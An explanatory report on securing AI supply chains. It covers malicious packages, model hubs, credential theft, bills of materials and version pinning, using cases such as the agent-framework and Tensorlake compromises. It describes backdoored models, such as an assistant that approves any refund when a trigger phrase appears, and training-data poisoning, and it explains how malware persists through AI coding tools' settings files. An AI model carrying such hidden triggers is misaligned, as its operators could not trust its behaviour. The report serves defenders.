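# Securing AI supply chains: attacks through models and software dependencies, and what common standards could fix

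## What an AI system depends on, and how an attacker gets in through it

An AI supply chain is everything made by other people that goes into building or running an AI system: software, models, data, build tools and hosted services. In a supply chain attack, the attacker corrupts one of these parts instead of breaking into the target directly, and the target then brings in the corrupted part through its normal routine. The method predates the current generation of AI. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds, and reached about 18,000 organisations.

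AI systems consist mostly of ordinary software, so much of what follows is about that. The trained model is the exception, because engineers can read a program's code and work out roughly what it will do, but they can't do that with the billions of numbers in a model.

### One assistant and its parts

Suppose a small software company builds a customer-service assistant for an online furniture shop. The assistant answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and can issue small refunds. The software company is the developer, which builds the system, and the shop is the deployer, which runs it for users. Many organisations are both. The parts of this invented example are typical.

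In March 2026 the cyber security agencies of eight countries, led by Australia's, released joint guidance on AI supply chains. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, lists six types of component: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

Training data enters the assistant at several points. The assistant is built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The model's makers trained it on data that neither the software company nor the shop has seen. The developer then fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on a public dataset of support conversations and on the shop's old chats. The assistant also looks up the shop's help articles while it answers. These articles shape its answers without training the model, and staff can change them at any time.

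The model's weights come with a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and often with code for loading the model. The developer's fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the original ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each of these as a way in for an attacker. For example, a malicious adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

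Software is the largest group by far. The developer installs perhaps a few dozen packages, which are bundles of reusable code. Each is a dependency, a component that the assistant's software needs to work. Most have dependencies of their own, called indirect dependencies, which nobody at the software company chose. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage of an AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those through all their own dependencies gives 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the 48 projects, dependencies add nearly four more. A furniture shop's assistant would use far fewer than 48 such projects, so the ratio is more informative here than the totals.

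Many packages also depend on the same few libraries. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 packages for working with language models and found that the five most connected had an average of 1,207 dependents. Flaws in one package, the model-loading library transformers, can affect more than 1,300 others. The study examined accidental flaws, but a malicious release could spread through the same dependencies.

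The assistant also depends on the developer's build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated software that tests, assembles and publishes it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such pipelines hold credentials for package registries, model registries and the live servers, so an attacker who compromises one pipeline can reach all of them.

The assistant also depends on agent add-ons. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text, so the assistant becomes one when it issues a refund. It issues refunds through a tool server, a program that offers an agent actions or data through a standard interface, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The developer has also downloaded a skill for warranty claims, which is a set of instructions, with some code, that tell an agent how to do a task. The eight-country guidance mentions agents only in passing, and add-ons fit its categories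 awkwardly because some are software, such as a skill that runs on the shop's server, and others are third-party services, such as a tool server that a payment company operates.

Infrastructure and hardware are the rented servers, storage and graphics processors that run the model, and their drivers and firmware. NCSC-NZ considers most of their risks the same as those of any other computer system. The remaining third-party service in the example is a commercial model, hosted by its maker and used for languages in which the downloaded model performs poorly.

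A developer who wants to track all this needs a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. People call it an SBOM when it covers software and an AI BOM when it includes models and data.

### How registries and model hubs work

The packages come from a package registry, a public site from which tools install software automatically. Python's is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. PyPI holds roughly 9.9 million releases (PyPI, 2026), and its users created more than 130,000 new projects in 2025 (PyPI, 2025). The developer gives the installer a list of package names. The installer fetches those packages, reads which others they require, and fetches those too, until nothing is missing.

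Almost anyone can publish a package on PyPI. According to its *Common questions*, publishers need a verified email address and a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. A project's maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions, can upload whatever they like under its name. PyPI (2023) says its central promise to users is that only the people associated with a project can change it, and that this promise depends on the security of every account.

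Some of PyPI's rules limit what an attacker can do. Nobody can reuse a file name, even after deleting the file, so an attacker who takes over a project can't quietly replace an old release and has to publish a new one. PyPI also refuses project names that are confusingly close to existing ones. It blocks the name "requirements.txt" because people who mean to install from a file of that name often mistype the command, and would otherwise install a stranger's package. But when an owner deletes a project, any other user, including an attacker, can take its name.

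The model comes from a model hub, a public site for sharing trained models and datasets. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models and 1.5 million datasets. Each sits in a repository, a folder with a full history of changes, and registered users can create repositories and upload to them. If a company or university has an organisation account, every member can contribute to its repositories unless an administrator sets narrower roles. The files behind a model's name can change, unlike those in a PyPI release. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download tool fetches the latest version by default, and users who want an exact version must specify its identifier.

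The hub scans uploads for malware and checks pickle files for suspicious code. Pickle is a Python format commonly used for models, and opening a pickle file can run code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* calls the scanning "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for checking files.

### What hashes, signatures and credentials do

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. PyPI lists hashes for every file it hosts, so developers can check that a download is identical to what the maintainer uploaded. This check detects tampering in transit, but it doesn't detect a malicious file that an attacker uploaded from the maintainer's account, because the listed hash was computed from that file.

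A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly this file. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, but not that it is safe. A provenance record adds a signed statement of where, how and from which source the file was built. The record is only as reliable as the system that issues it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a build pipeline controlled by an attacker will put valid signatures on malicious output.

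Trained models are also harder to verify than ordinary programs. Outsiders can often check a program by rebuilding it from its source and comparing hashes. But two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and outsiders can't use a model's hash to verify how it was trained.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. They matter more here than anything else in the list, because in practice anyone who holds the right credential can publish. Many credentials are stored on ordinary work computers. For example, logging in to the model hub from the command line saves an access token on the user's machine, and Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* says the token renews automatically as long as the user keeps using it.

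Registries have been trying to make such tokens less useful to thieves. Under Trusted Publishing, the build pipeline proves its identity at release and receives a token that lasts at most 15 minutes, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced the equivalent for models in June. But PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a weakness in the pipeline can then be as bad as a stolen credential, and that a valid token is not evidence that the code is harmless.

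### The four steps of an attack

Most of these attacks follow the same steps. The attacker gains publishing access to something people trust, or publishes an imitation of it, and waits for a victim's system to install or load it automatically. The attacker's code then runs with the victim's privileges, and the attacker uses the credentials found there to reach the next target.

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the first version, which stops anyone from installing it, but that the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second. Attackers also compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many different models, in March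 and October of the same year, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Imitating a package takes less work than taking over a real one. An attacker registers a name one typo away from that of a popular package, a trick known as typosquatting, or takes a name that its owner has given up.

After that the attacker needs no further contact with the victim. Agent-framework had about 192,000 downloads a month, many of them presumably by unattended build pipelines. The importance of a short window is clearer in a smaller case, the npm package of Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents in isolated environments. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the package had around 12,000 downloads a week and that researchers spotted the malicious release of 8 October about 11 minutes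 after publication. At the average rate, that is some 13 downloads before detection, plus any between detection and removal. Such figures support a waiting period, a rule that no package version is installed until it has been public for a set time. Models have the same weakness. In February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

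Once malicious code runs, it can do whatever the person or program that started it can do. Tensorlake's product isolates code written by AI agents, and that isolation worked, but the malware ran while developers were installing the package on their own computers and build machines, outside any isolation. In agent-framework, the malicious code ran every time Python started, even if nobody used the framework, and the framework kept working normally. The code collected credential files for cloud accounts, Git, npm, Docker and Hugging Face. It also tried to obtain fresh cloud tokens, though the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that it got any. On the furniture shop's live server, the same code would find the keys to the order database and the refund tool.

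Attackers can use stolen credentials to spread malware further. The Tensorlake malware looked up which other packages the victim's account could publish and tried to spread through them. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian report on findings by Aikido Security, shows how large such attacks can get. Between 10 and 12 November 2026, attackers used 4,833 compromised accounts on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, to plant malicious changes in 8,093 repositories. In 7,309 of them, they altered existing build scripts. They were after cloud credentials and keys for AI services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

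### Stealing, altering, spreading

Attackers use this route for different purposes, and each requires a different response from the defender. If they want to steal from the machine, the damage is limited to what the machine could reach, and the victim can replace the credentials and rebuild. If they want the attack to spread, the victim's own users are also in danger and need to be warned quickly.

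Unlike the other attacks, altering the model's behaviour needs no malicious program on the machine. The attacker tampers with the weights, or with data that someone later trains on, and the harm comes from the model's answers. The furniture assistant might behave perfectly in every test but approve any refund when a customer's message contains a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor, and replacing passwords does not remove it.

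The evidence for this third aim, altering models, is thinner than for theft and spreading, which are documented with named packages, dates and counts. Researchers have shown that it is feasible, and Cesarano and Monperrus cite work that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at 60 dollars. NCSC-NZ says that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but names no incident. The evidence could be thinner because altering models is rarer, or because it is much harder to notice.

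### Who can close which way in

| Way in | What the developer controls | What the deployer controls | What neither controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked or look-alike package | Which packages and versions to install, and when | When to accept the developer's updates | How well maintainers guard their accounts |
| Developer's build pipeline | Access, credentials and release approval | Security terms in the contract | Flaws in the build service itself |
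| Tampered model file | Source, exact version and file format | The same, if it replaces the model itself | The security of the model publisher's account |
| Poisoned data | The data for fine-tuning | Its own help articles and chat records | The base model's original training data |
| Agent add-on | Which add-ons to ship | Which to connect, and what they may do | Later changes by the add-on's maker |
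| Hosted service | Whether to build on it | What data to send, and contract terms | A breach or silent change at the provider |
| Drivers and firmware | Which hardware to support | Signed updates, on machines it runs | The manufacturer's own security |

In practice, the last column is longest for hosted models. A provider can change a model without changing its name. The shop can restore its own older software, but it can return to the older model only if the provider still offers it. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus that involved no attacker, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months on one widely cited test. A customer would have had trouble telling such a change from sabotage.

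The developer and the shop can still limit what anything in that column can reach if it is corrupted. If the refund tool caps each payment and the server can connect only to approved addresses, a malicious package can take little and can't easily send it out.

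## Listing the components: bills of materials for software and AI

When a package or model turns out to be malicious, every organisation that might use it has to find out whether it is affected. Without a bill of materials, staff have to search servers, build logs and developers' laptops, and they may still miss a copy that another package brought in. With a current list for every system, they can search for the component's name and have a first answer in minutes. This speed is the main benefit of the lists during an attack, but they also help organisations manage licences and find components with known flaws that aren't malicious.

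### Making a list

Two formats are in wide use: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a foundation for software security. People can read both and programs can process them, and both now have some fields for AI. CycloneDX is also an international standard. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers machine learning models, and OWASP has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026. A short CycloneDX entry for an invented package looks like this:

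```
{ "type": "library",
  "name": "httplark",
  "version": "0.9.4",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/httplark@0.9.4" }
```

The last line is a package URL, which combines the registry, name and version in one string that a program can look up. According to Package URL's *PURL TYPES*, the version of a Hugging Face model is its commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the model's repository.

Developers rarely write such entries by hand. Generators such as Syft and Trivy read a project's files and produce the list, and GitHub can generate one for the repositories it hosts. The list's contents depend on when the tool runs. Before the build, it can read only the source code and declared dependencies. After the build, it examines the finished product, which may contain undeclared components and lack tools that only the build machine used. Both lists are worth keeping, because malware that runs during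 installation can steal a build machine's credentials without ending up in the product.

The accuracy of a generated list also depends on the file the generator reads. A project file names the direct dependencies and the range of versions the developers will accept. A lock file records the exact version of every package the installer chose, including indirect dependencies. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) showed, in tests on 2,414 open-source repositories, that generators produce accurate and consistent lists from lock files. It attributes much of the inconsistency in earlier studies to project files.

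Tools that generate software bills of materials mostly look for packages, so the developer has to add the models, datasets, skills, tool servers and hosted services. The developer should compute each model's hash from the file the system loads, because a tool that fills in an entry from the model's hub page records what is on that page, and the file on the server may be older.

### The G7 minimum elements for AI

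On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cyber security agencies, published a voluntary set of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The set has 50 fields in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, with which tool and at what stage of the build; the author's signature; how components depend on each other |
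| System | 9 | The system's name, producer, version, components and intended use; how data moves between the parts and to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, licence, training methods, limitations and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identifier, hash, origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
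| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy, and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation, and operating figures, such as uptime |

During an attack, an organisation needs four of these fields first. The model identifier shows whether it uses the model named in a warning, and the hash shows whether its file matches the one in the warning. Lineage records which earlier models a model was made from, and the dependency relationship shows which systems contain a bad component.

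In the G7 scheme, lineage belongs in the "Model description" field, along with the model's capabilities and limitations. That field is written in prose, which a program can't reliably use to trace a model's ancestors. But the dependency relationship field can also record that one component is largely derived from another, so a developer who enters a model's parent there creates a link that software can follow.

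Agents fit less well. The group considered but left out a field for how much a system may decide by itself, which would help in judging the damage a compromise could do. Skills and tool servers have no cluster of their own, so a developer has to enter them as system components or describe them under data flow.

The G7 fields add to the general ones for software, which changed soon afterwards. The US cyber security agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) on 29 July. It replaces a 2021 version and increases the number of data fields from seven to 17. The additions include hashes, licences, the name of the tool and the stage of the build. The new version also calls for all dependencies at every depth, not only the direct ones required in 2021. SBOM authors should mark missing information as either unknown or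 withheld, so that customers can tell whether asking again is worthwhile.

CISA added no fields for AI, and two of its general rules suit models poorly. The first allows a list to leave out files that aren't code, which a developer could take to include a model's weights. The second defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to work. A fine-tuned model can run without the model it was derived from, so the parent model might not be listed. The G7 version handles both cases better because it includes a hash of the weights and a way to record which model another was derived from.

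### Searching the furniture assistant's list

Here is a shortened list of the components in the assistant from the previous section. All the names are invented, and the identifiers and hashes are cut short.

| Line | Component | Identifier, version or hash | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant | Release 3.2.0 | The system itself |
| 2 | ticketflow, a package for support chats | pkg:pypi/ticketflow@1.8.2 | Included in 1 |
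| 3 | httplark, a package for web requests | pkg:pypi/httplark@0.9.4 | Included in 2 |
| 4 | modelbay, a package for loading models | pkg:pypi/modelbay@5.1.0 | Included in 1 |
| 5 | Larch, a base model | pkg:huggingface/larch-lab/larch@4c1e… | Not loaded itself; training data unknown |
| 6 | Larch Chat, the model that the assistant runs | pkg:huggingface/birch-ai/larch-chat@b07d…; hash 91fa… | Derived from 5; included in 1 |
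| 7 | Furniture adapter | Version 12; hash e3c8… | Trained on top of 6; included in 1 |
| 8 | Public support conversations | Dataset commit 77a2… | Used to train 7 |
| 9 | The shop's old chats | Copy of 1 September 2026 | Used to train 7 |
| 10 | Warranty skill | Version 2.1; hash 5d40… | Included in 1 |
| 11 | Refund tool server | Run by the payment company; version unknown | Called by 1 |
| 12 | Hosted model for other languages | Dated version of 15 August 2026; hash unknown | Called by 1 |

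Suppose a warning arrives that httplark 0.9.4 steals credentials. The developer searches the list for the package's identifier and finds it on line 3. Nobody at the software company chose this package, but the list shows that the assistant depends on ticketflow, which depends on httplark. The developer therefore knows that the current release is affected and which dependency to deal with. Searching the lists for earlier releases then shows when httplark 0.9.4 was first included, and therefore which servers and credentials were exposed. This works only if every release has its own list, as CISA recommends. If the warning had been about version 0.9.5, the list would show that this release was unaffected, but the laptop of a programmer who had tried the newer version could still be affected.

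A month later, researchers report a backdoor in Larch, at the commit listed in line 5. The assistant never loads Larch, and a search for the hash of Larch's weights would find nothing, because the further training that produced Larch Chat changed the weights. The link from line 6 to line 5 connects the assistant to the warning. The developer still has to test whether the backdoor survived the extra training, but knows which model to test. Hashes are more useful when someone has uploaded an exact copy of a bad model under a new name, because the copy has the same hash.

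### Where real lists fall short

The furniture assistant's list is unusually good. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined the lists that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular repositories in ten programming languages. None met even the 2021 minimum, because GitHub never names the supplier of a component. A search for a malicious package can work without the supplier's name, but the gaps in version numbers are more serious. Only 29.9% of the lists for Python projects gave a version for every direct dependency, compared with 96.2% for JavaScript. When a package's version is missing, GitHub also leaves out everything that package depends on. In the furniture example, a missing version for ticketflow would remove httplark from the list, and the search would wrongly find nothing.

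This weakness matters for AI because the field's main programming language is Python, whose standard installer, pip, traditionally writes no lock file. Developers can avoid much of the problem by using a tool that writes one, such as Poetry.

Different generators also produce different lists for the same project. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators on 3,287 repositories. On average, their results matched for only 7.84% to 12.77% of packages, depending on the language. The main problems remained when the researchers repeated the test a year later, in October 2025.

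CISA is more optimistic about the data, considering it good enough for recipients to expect accuracy. It wants them to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the component isn't on their list. On the evidence above, they can safely conclude this only if they know how the list was made. The new fields for the tool and the build stage are useful because they help recipients find that out.

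Many lists also lack the relationships that led from httplark to the assistant. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) scanned 78,612 lists from public code and found that 52.9% of the readable ones had no dependency relationships. One bulk-generation project had produced almost half the files, and without them the share was 42.3%. The choice between SPDX and CycloneDX explained only 0.1% of the variation, while the family of tool that made the list explained about 41%. A developer choosing a generator should therefore check its output for relationships before considering the format.

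If a bill of materials shows no path from the product to a component, some security tools treat the component as unreachable and drop the alert. In a test on 18 such lists, with the marker for known exploitation switched off, this rule suppressed 5 of 14 confirmed cases of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, including Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a Java logging library. Zięba-Kozarzewski recommends treating a missing path as unknown.

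Filtering alerts still makes sense for accidental flaws. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, 92.0% of vulnerability scanner alerts were false alarms, mostly about flawed code that the application never ran. Checking which functions the application calls removed 61.9% of them. But malicious code like that in agent-framework runs even if the application never calls it, so any match with a malicious package deserves a response.

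#### Models and their training data

AI BOMs identify models reliably but often omit where they came from. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no list scored above 68.7. Every list had the model's name, version and identifier, which is enough to respond to a warning about that exact model. Only 39.35% named any training dataset, and only 211 lists (0.22%) had a description that wasn't just a placeholder. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in every list, which may be partly due to the generator.

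So if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, most model users can't look up whether their model was trained on it. The furniture company can answer that question for lines 8 and 9, which it chose itself, but not for Larch. It can only record Larch's training data as unknown and ask the model's makers.

Records of which models were built from which are also incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that uploaders had left empty more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse (such as fine-tuning or merging). The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. Such predictions can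 help a developer decide where to look after a warning, but they don't prove how a model was made.

Model makers could fill some of these gaps when they train a model. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that drafts the entries from a project's training records and code. In an evaluation on only eight projects, 91% of 124 fields were rated perfect or good.

Even a complete entry can go out of date, because the model behind a name can change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts gpt-4o, a name that the provider can move to a newer model, with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a fixed version. If an entry lists only a name like gpt-4o, readers can't tell which model the application used on a given date.

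Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases and found that developers tend to add models without replacing the earlier ones. A bill of materials should therefore show which models are still in use. Otherwise, staff responding to an emergency may lose time investigating a model that nobody runs.

#### Lists that nobody searches

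An accurate list can still be useless if it sits in a folder with the contract documents. In a Linux Foundation survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 90% of 341 organisations were adopting SBOMs or planning to, but this doesn't show how many search the lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that a list alone is not enough and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In practice, the developer puts the lists for all releases in one database and has a program compare them with each new warning. A simple test is to pick an obscure package from a live server and time how long staff take to name every system that contains it.

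### What a list can't do

One objection to bills of materials is that a list doesn't stop attacks. The malicious version of agent-framework would have appeared as an ordinary entry, with the right name, a real version number and a matching hash. By the time anyone published a warning, the code could already have copied the victim's credentials. An organisation with little time for security might reasonably start by limiting what gets installed and what an installed package can access.

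A list can still shorten the search, which matters because stolen credentials stay useful to the attacker until the victim knows which ones to replace. CISA expects organisations with lists to respond significantly faster than those without, but gives no measurements. The gain probably varies a lot. A company with one product can search its lock file directly and learn almost as much about its packages as it would from a list, though not about its models. An organisation with hundreds of systems has much more to gain. So does the furniture shop, which can't see the developer's lock file and, without a list, has to wait for the developer to call.

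## Choosing and installing software packages

A bill of materials records a malicious package only after it has entered the software. How to keep one out depends on which of three main methods the attacker uses. The attacker may give the package a name that resembles a popular one, publish it publicly under the same name as a company's private package, or publish a malicious release of a genuine package.

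### How a bad package arrives

In July 2017 a user called HackTask uploaded 40 malicious packages to npm under names close to those of popular packages. According to *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021), they went undiscovered for 12 days, and an estimated 50 users downloaded one. The survey also describes "jeIlyfish", a PyPI package that stole the keys developers use to log in to servers. Its name replaced the first l in jellyfish with a capital I, which looks the same in many fonts. According to *CHASE* (2026), PyPI had to suspend new package uploads in March 2024 after attackers uploaded lookalikes in bulk.

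Attackers use the same trick on people who install AI toolkits. In April 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, reported malicious code in an npm package called agent-framework-web, which sounds like a companion to Microsoft's Python toolkit. AI coding assistants have made this worse by suggesting package names that don't exist, which attackers can then register. The best protection against lookalikes is to copy the package name from the project's own website and have a second person check every new dependency. This takes a few minutes each time, and most teams add new packages much less often than they update old ones.

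The second route, dependency confusion, works even when the developer types the package name correctly. Suppose the furniture assistant's developer keeps a private package called sofa-refunds on a company server and uses an installer that searches both that server and PyPI. Anyone can register sofa-refunds on PyPI with a higher version number, and if the installer takes the highest version it finds, it will choose the stranger's package. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building AI models. Its daily test builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. An attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and for about five days people who installed the test builds on Linux with pip received the attacker's version.

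Companies can prevent this by configuring the installer to get each private package from a specified registry. The JavaScript installer pnpm, for example, can fetch every package whose name begins with a company's prefix from that company's server. The setting takes a few lines, but it has to be on every laptop and build machine.

With a malicious release of a genuine package, there is nothing wrong with the name or the publisher's account, so checking them doesn't help.

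### Why installing a package can be enough

npm packages can contain install scripts, also called hooks, which are commands that run before, during or after installation. They have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the user's type of computer. Until July 2026 npm ran them automatically, including those of indirect dependencies. GitHub, which owns npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reported.

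Python packages that arrive as source code can also run commands while the installer builds them. Prebuilt packages don't, but they can leave behind a startup file. Whenever Python starts, it reads the files ending in .pth in its package folder, mostly to locate other code, and executes any line that begins with "import". According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, the startup file in the second malicious release of agent-framework was 23 bytes long and contained a single such line. The installer pip is a Python program, so running it would also start the malware, and StepSecurity advised victims to isolate their machines first. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which a startup file in a June release of pyphetools stole credentials.

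### Agent-framework, 17 November 2026

The attacker published version 1.26.1 of agent-framework through the PyPI publisher account associated with Microsoft. The framework kept working because the release still used Microsoft's genuine core package. The malware searched credential files and the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It sent what it found to a public service for testing web requests, in a single request labelled as telemetry.

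StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, three companies that look for malicious packages, caught the release. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later the attacker published version 1.26.2. According to Help Net Security, it restored a Microsoft file that the first release had altered and moved the startup code to a new file, where it was harder to spot. It also requested temporary tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. PyPI removed this version after about eight minutes.

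Nobody has published a count of victims. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads from the package's average of 287 an hour, but that matches only the 31 minutes the first release was available. Including the second release would give about 187. The true figure could be much lower, because many downloads are pinned to older versions.

It is also unclear how the attacker got in. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect someone gained access to an account with publishing rights. Microsoft made some of its source repositories private while it investigated. At the end of November, Microsoft still couldn't say when the agent-framework repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. The same article reports that attackers had used another Microsoft Python package,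 Durable Task, to spread malware in May.

### Tensorlake, 8 October 2026

The Tensorlake attack began in the project's source code. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) dates the first malicious change, made under a maintainer's name, to 01:20 UTC on 7 October. About a day later, the project's own release process published the malicious code to npm as version 0.5.144. Researchers identified it only after this release, within about 11 minutes. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) appeared at 02:54 UTC.

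An install script started the malware. Besides the usual cloud and registry credentials, it took the configuration files of five AI coding tools, including those that list the tool servers an agent can use. It also wrote settings files into the victim's other projects so it would run again when someone opened them in Claude Code or VS Code. Uninstalling the package would therefore not remove the malware. It created signed provenance records for the infected packages it republished, so users who checked only that a record existed would have accepted the packages.

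### Fixed versions and hashes

The first defence is to stop accepting new versions automatically. A developer can write down the exact version of a package, which people call pinning, together with the hash of its file. In the format that pip reads, an entry for the furniture assistant's chat package looks like this:

```
ticketflow==1.8.2 --hash=sha256:91b4…
```

When pip checks hashes, it refuses any file that doesn't match and requires a fixed version and a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies. A pipeline that had fixed agent-framework at 1.26.0, the last clean version, would have kept installing that version throughout the attack. Lock files would have protected developers unless they updated them while a malicious version was available, although IT-Administrator writes that lock files would not have protected anyone.

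Checking a package's hash blocks some attacks that checking its version number doesn't. In a dependency confusion attack, the impostor's file has a different hash, so the installation stops. The hash check also rejects a file that an attacker adds to an existing release. PyPI limits that risk by freezing releases after fourteen days, according to Stéphane Robert's blog.

Pinning only a project's direct dependencies to exact versions can increase its exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how npm would have chosen versions for a large sample of projects over 12 months, and found this increase in projects with 498 or more dependencies, counting indirect ones. About 26% of the GitHub repositories in its data were that large. The increase comes from how npm chooses versions. It tries to share one copy of a package among everything that needs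 it, but when a project pins an old version, another dependency may require a newer one. npm then installs a second copy, which still updates automatically.

A lock file fixes the version of every package an application uses, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. But a package's maintainers can't pass their lock file on to the applications that install it. Researchers calculated that fixing versions inside 100 well-chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of malicious updates by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass on all their fixed versions, the reduction could reach 75%.

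Small scripts need fixed versions too. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated an attack through a harmless script that named a dependency without a version. When the script is reviewed, the dependency is harmless or doesn't exist yet, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Later the attacker publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it the next time it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) discusses this attack because agent skills often contain such scripts. It concludes that fixed versions would prevent the attack with almost no extra work for the script's author.

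The larger drawback comes later, because fixed versions keep their known flaws until someone updates them. Many teams leave this to a bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes each new version as a change to the project. Earlier research found that 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily, and that other automated tools accepted 8.17% of its proposals. Accepting updates automatically brings back much of the risk that fixed versions removed.

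### The waiting period

In the agent-framework attack, waiting one day before installing new versions would have kept a pipeline from installing either malicious release, because PyPI removed both within about 41 minutes of the first upload. Without the wait, a pipeline that installed the newest version once an hour, at a minute unrelated to the attacker's timing, had a 39 in 60, or 65%, chance of installing one, because the releases were available for a total of 39 minutes within a single hour.

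The table shows the chances without a waiting period. The last column assumes that the 100 pipelines run on unrelated schedules.

| How often a pipeline installs the newest version | One pipeline | At least one of 100 pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Every hour | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Every six hours | 11% | Almost 100% |
| Every day | 2.7% | 94% |
| Every week | 0.4% | 32% |

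Suppose a malicious release stays on the registry for time T, the waiting period is W, and the pipeline installs the newest version at intervals of I. The chance of infection is (T − W) / I, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The pipeline is safe if the registry removes the release before the wait is over, but the wait only delays infection if the release outlasts it by more than one interval. For example, a daily pipeline with a seven-day wait would still install a malicious release that stayed up for 12 days.

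#### How long malicious releases stay up

How much it helps to wait before installing a newly released package depends heavily on the kind of attack. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days, with a median of 67, before anyone reported them publicly. A seven-day wait would have avoided fewer than half of them. Malicious packages can still stay available for years. According to *CHASE*, one that stole Amazon cloud credentials was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and reached 37,100 downloads.

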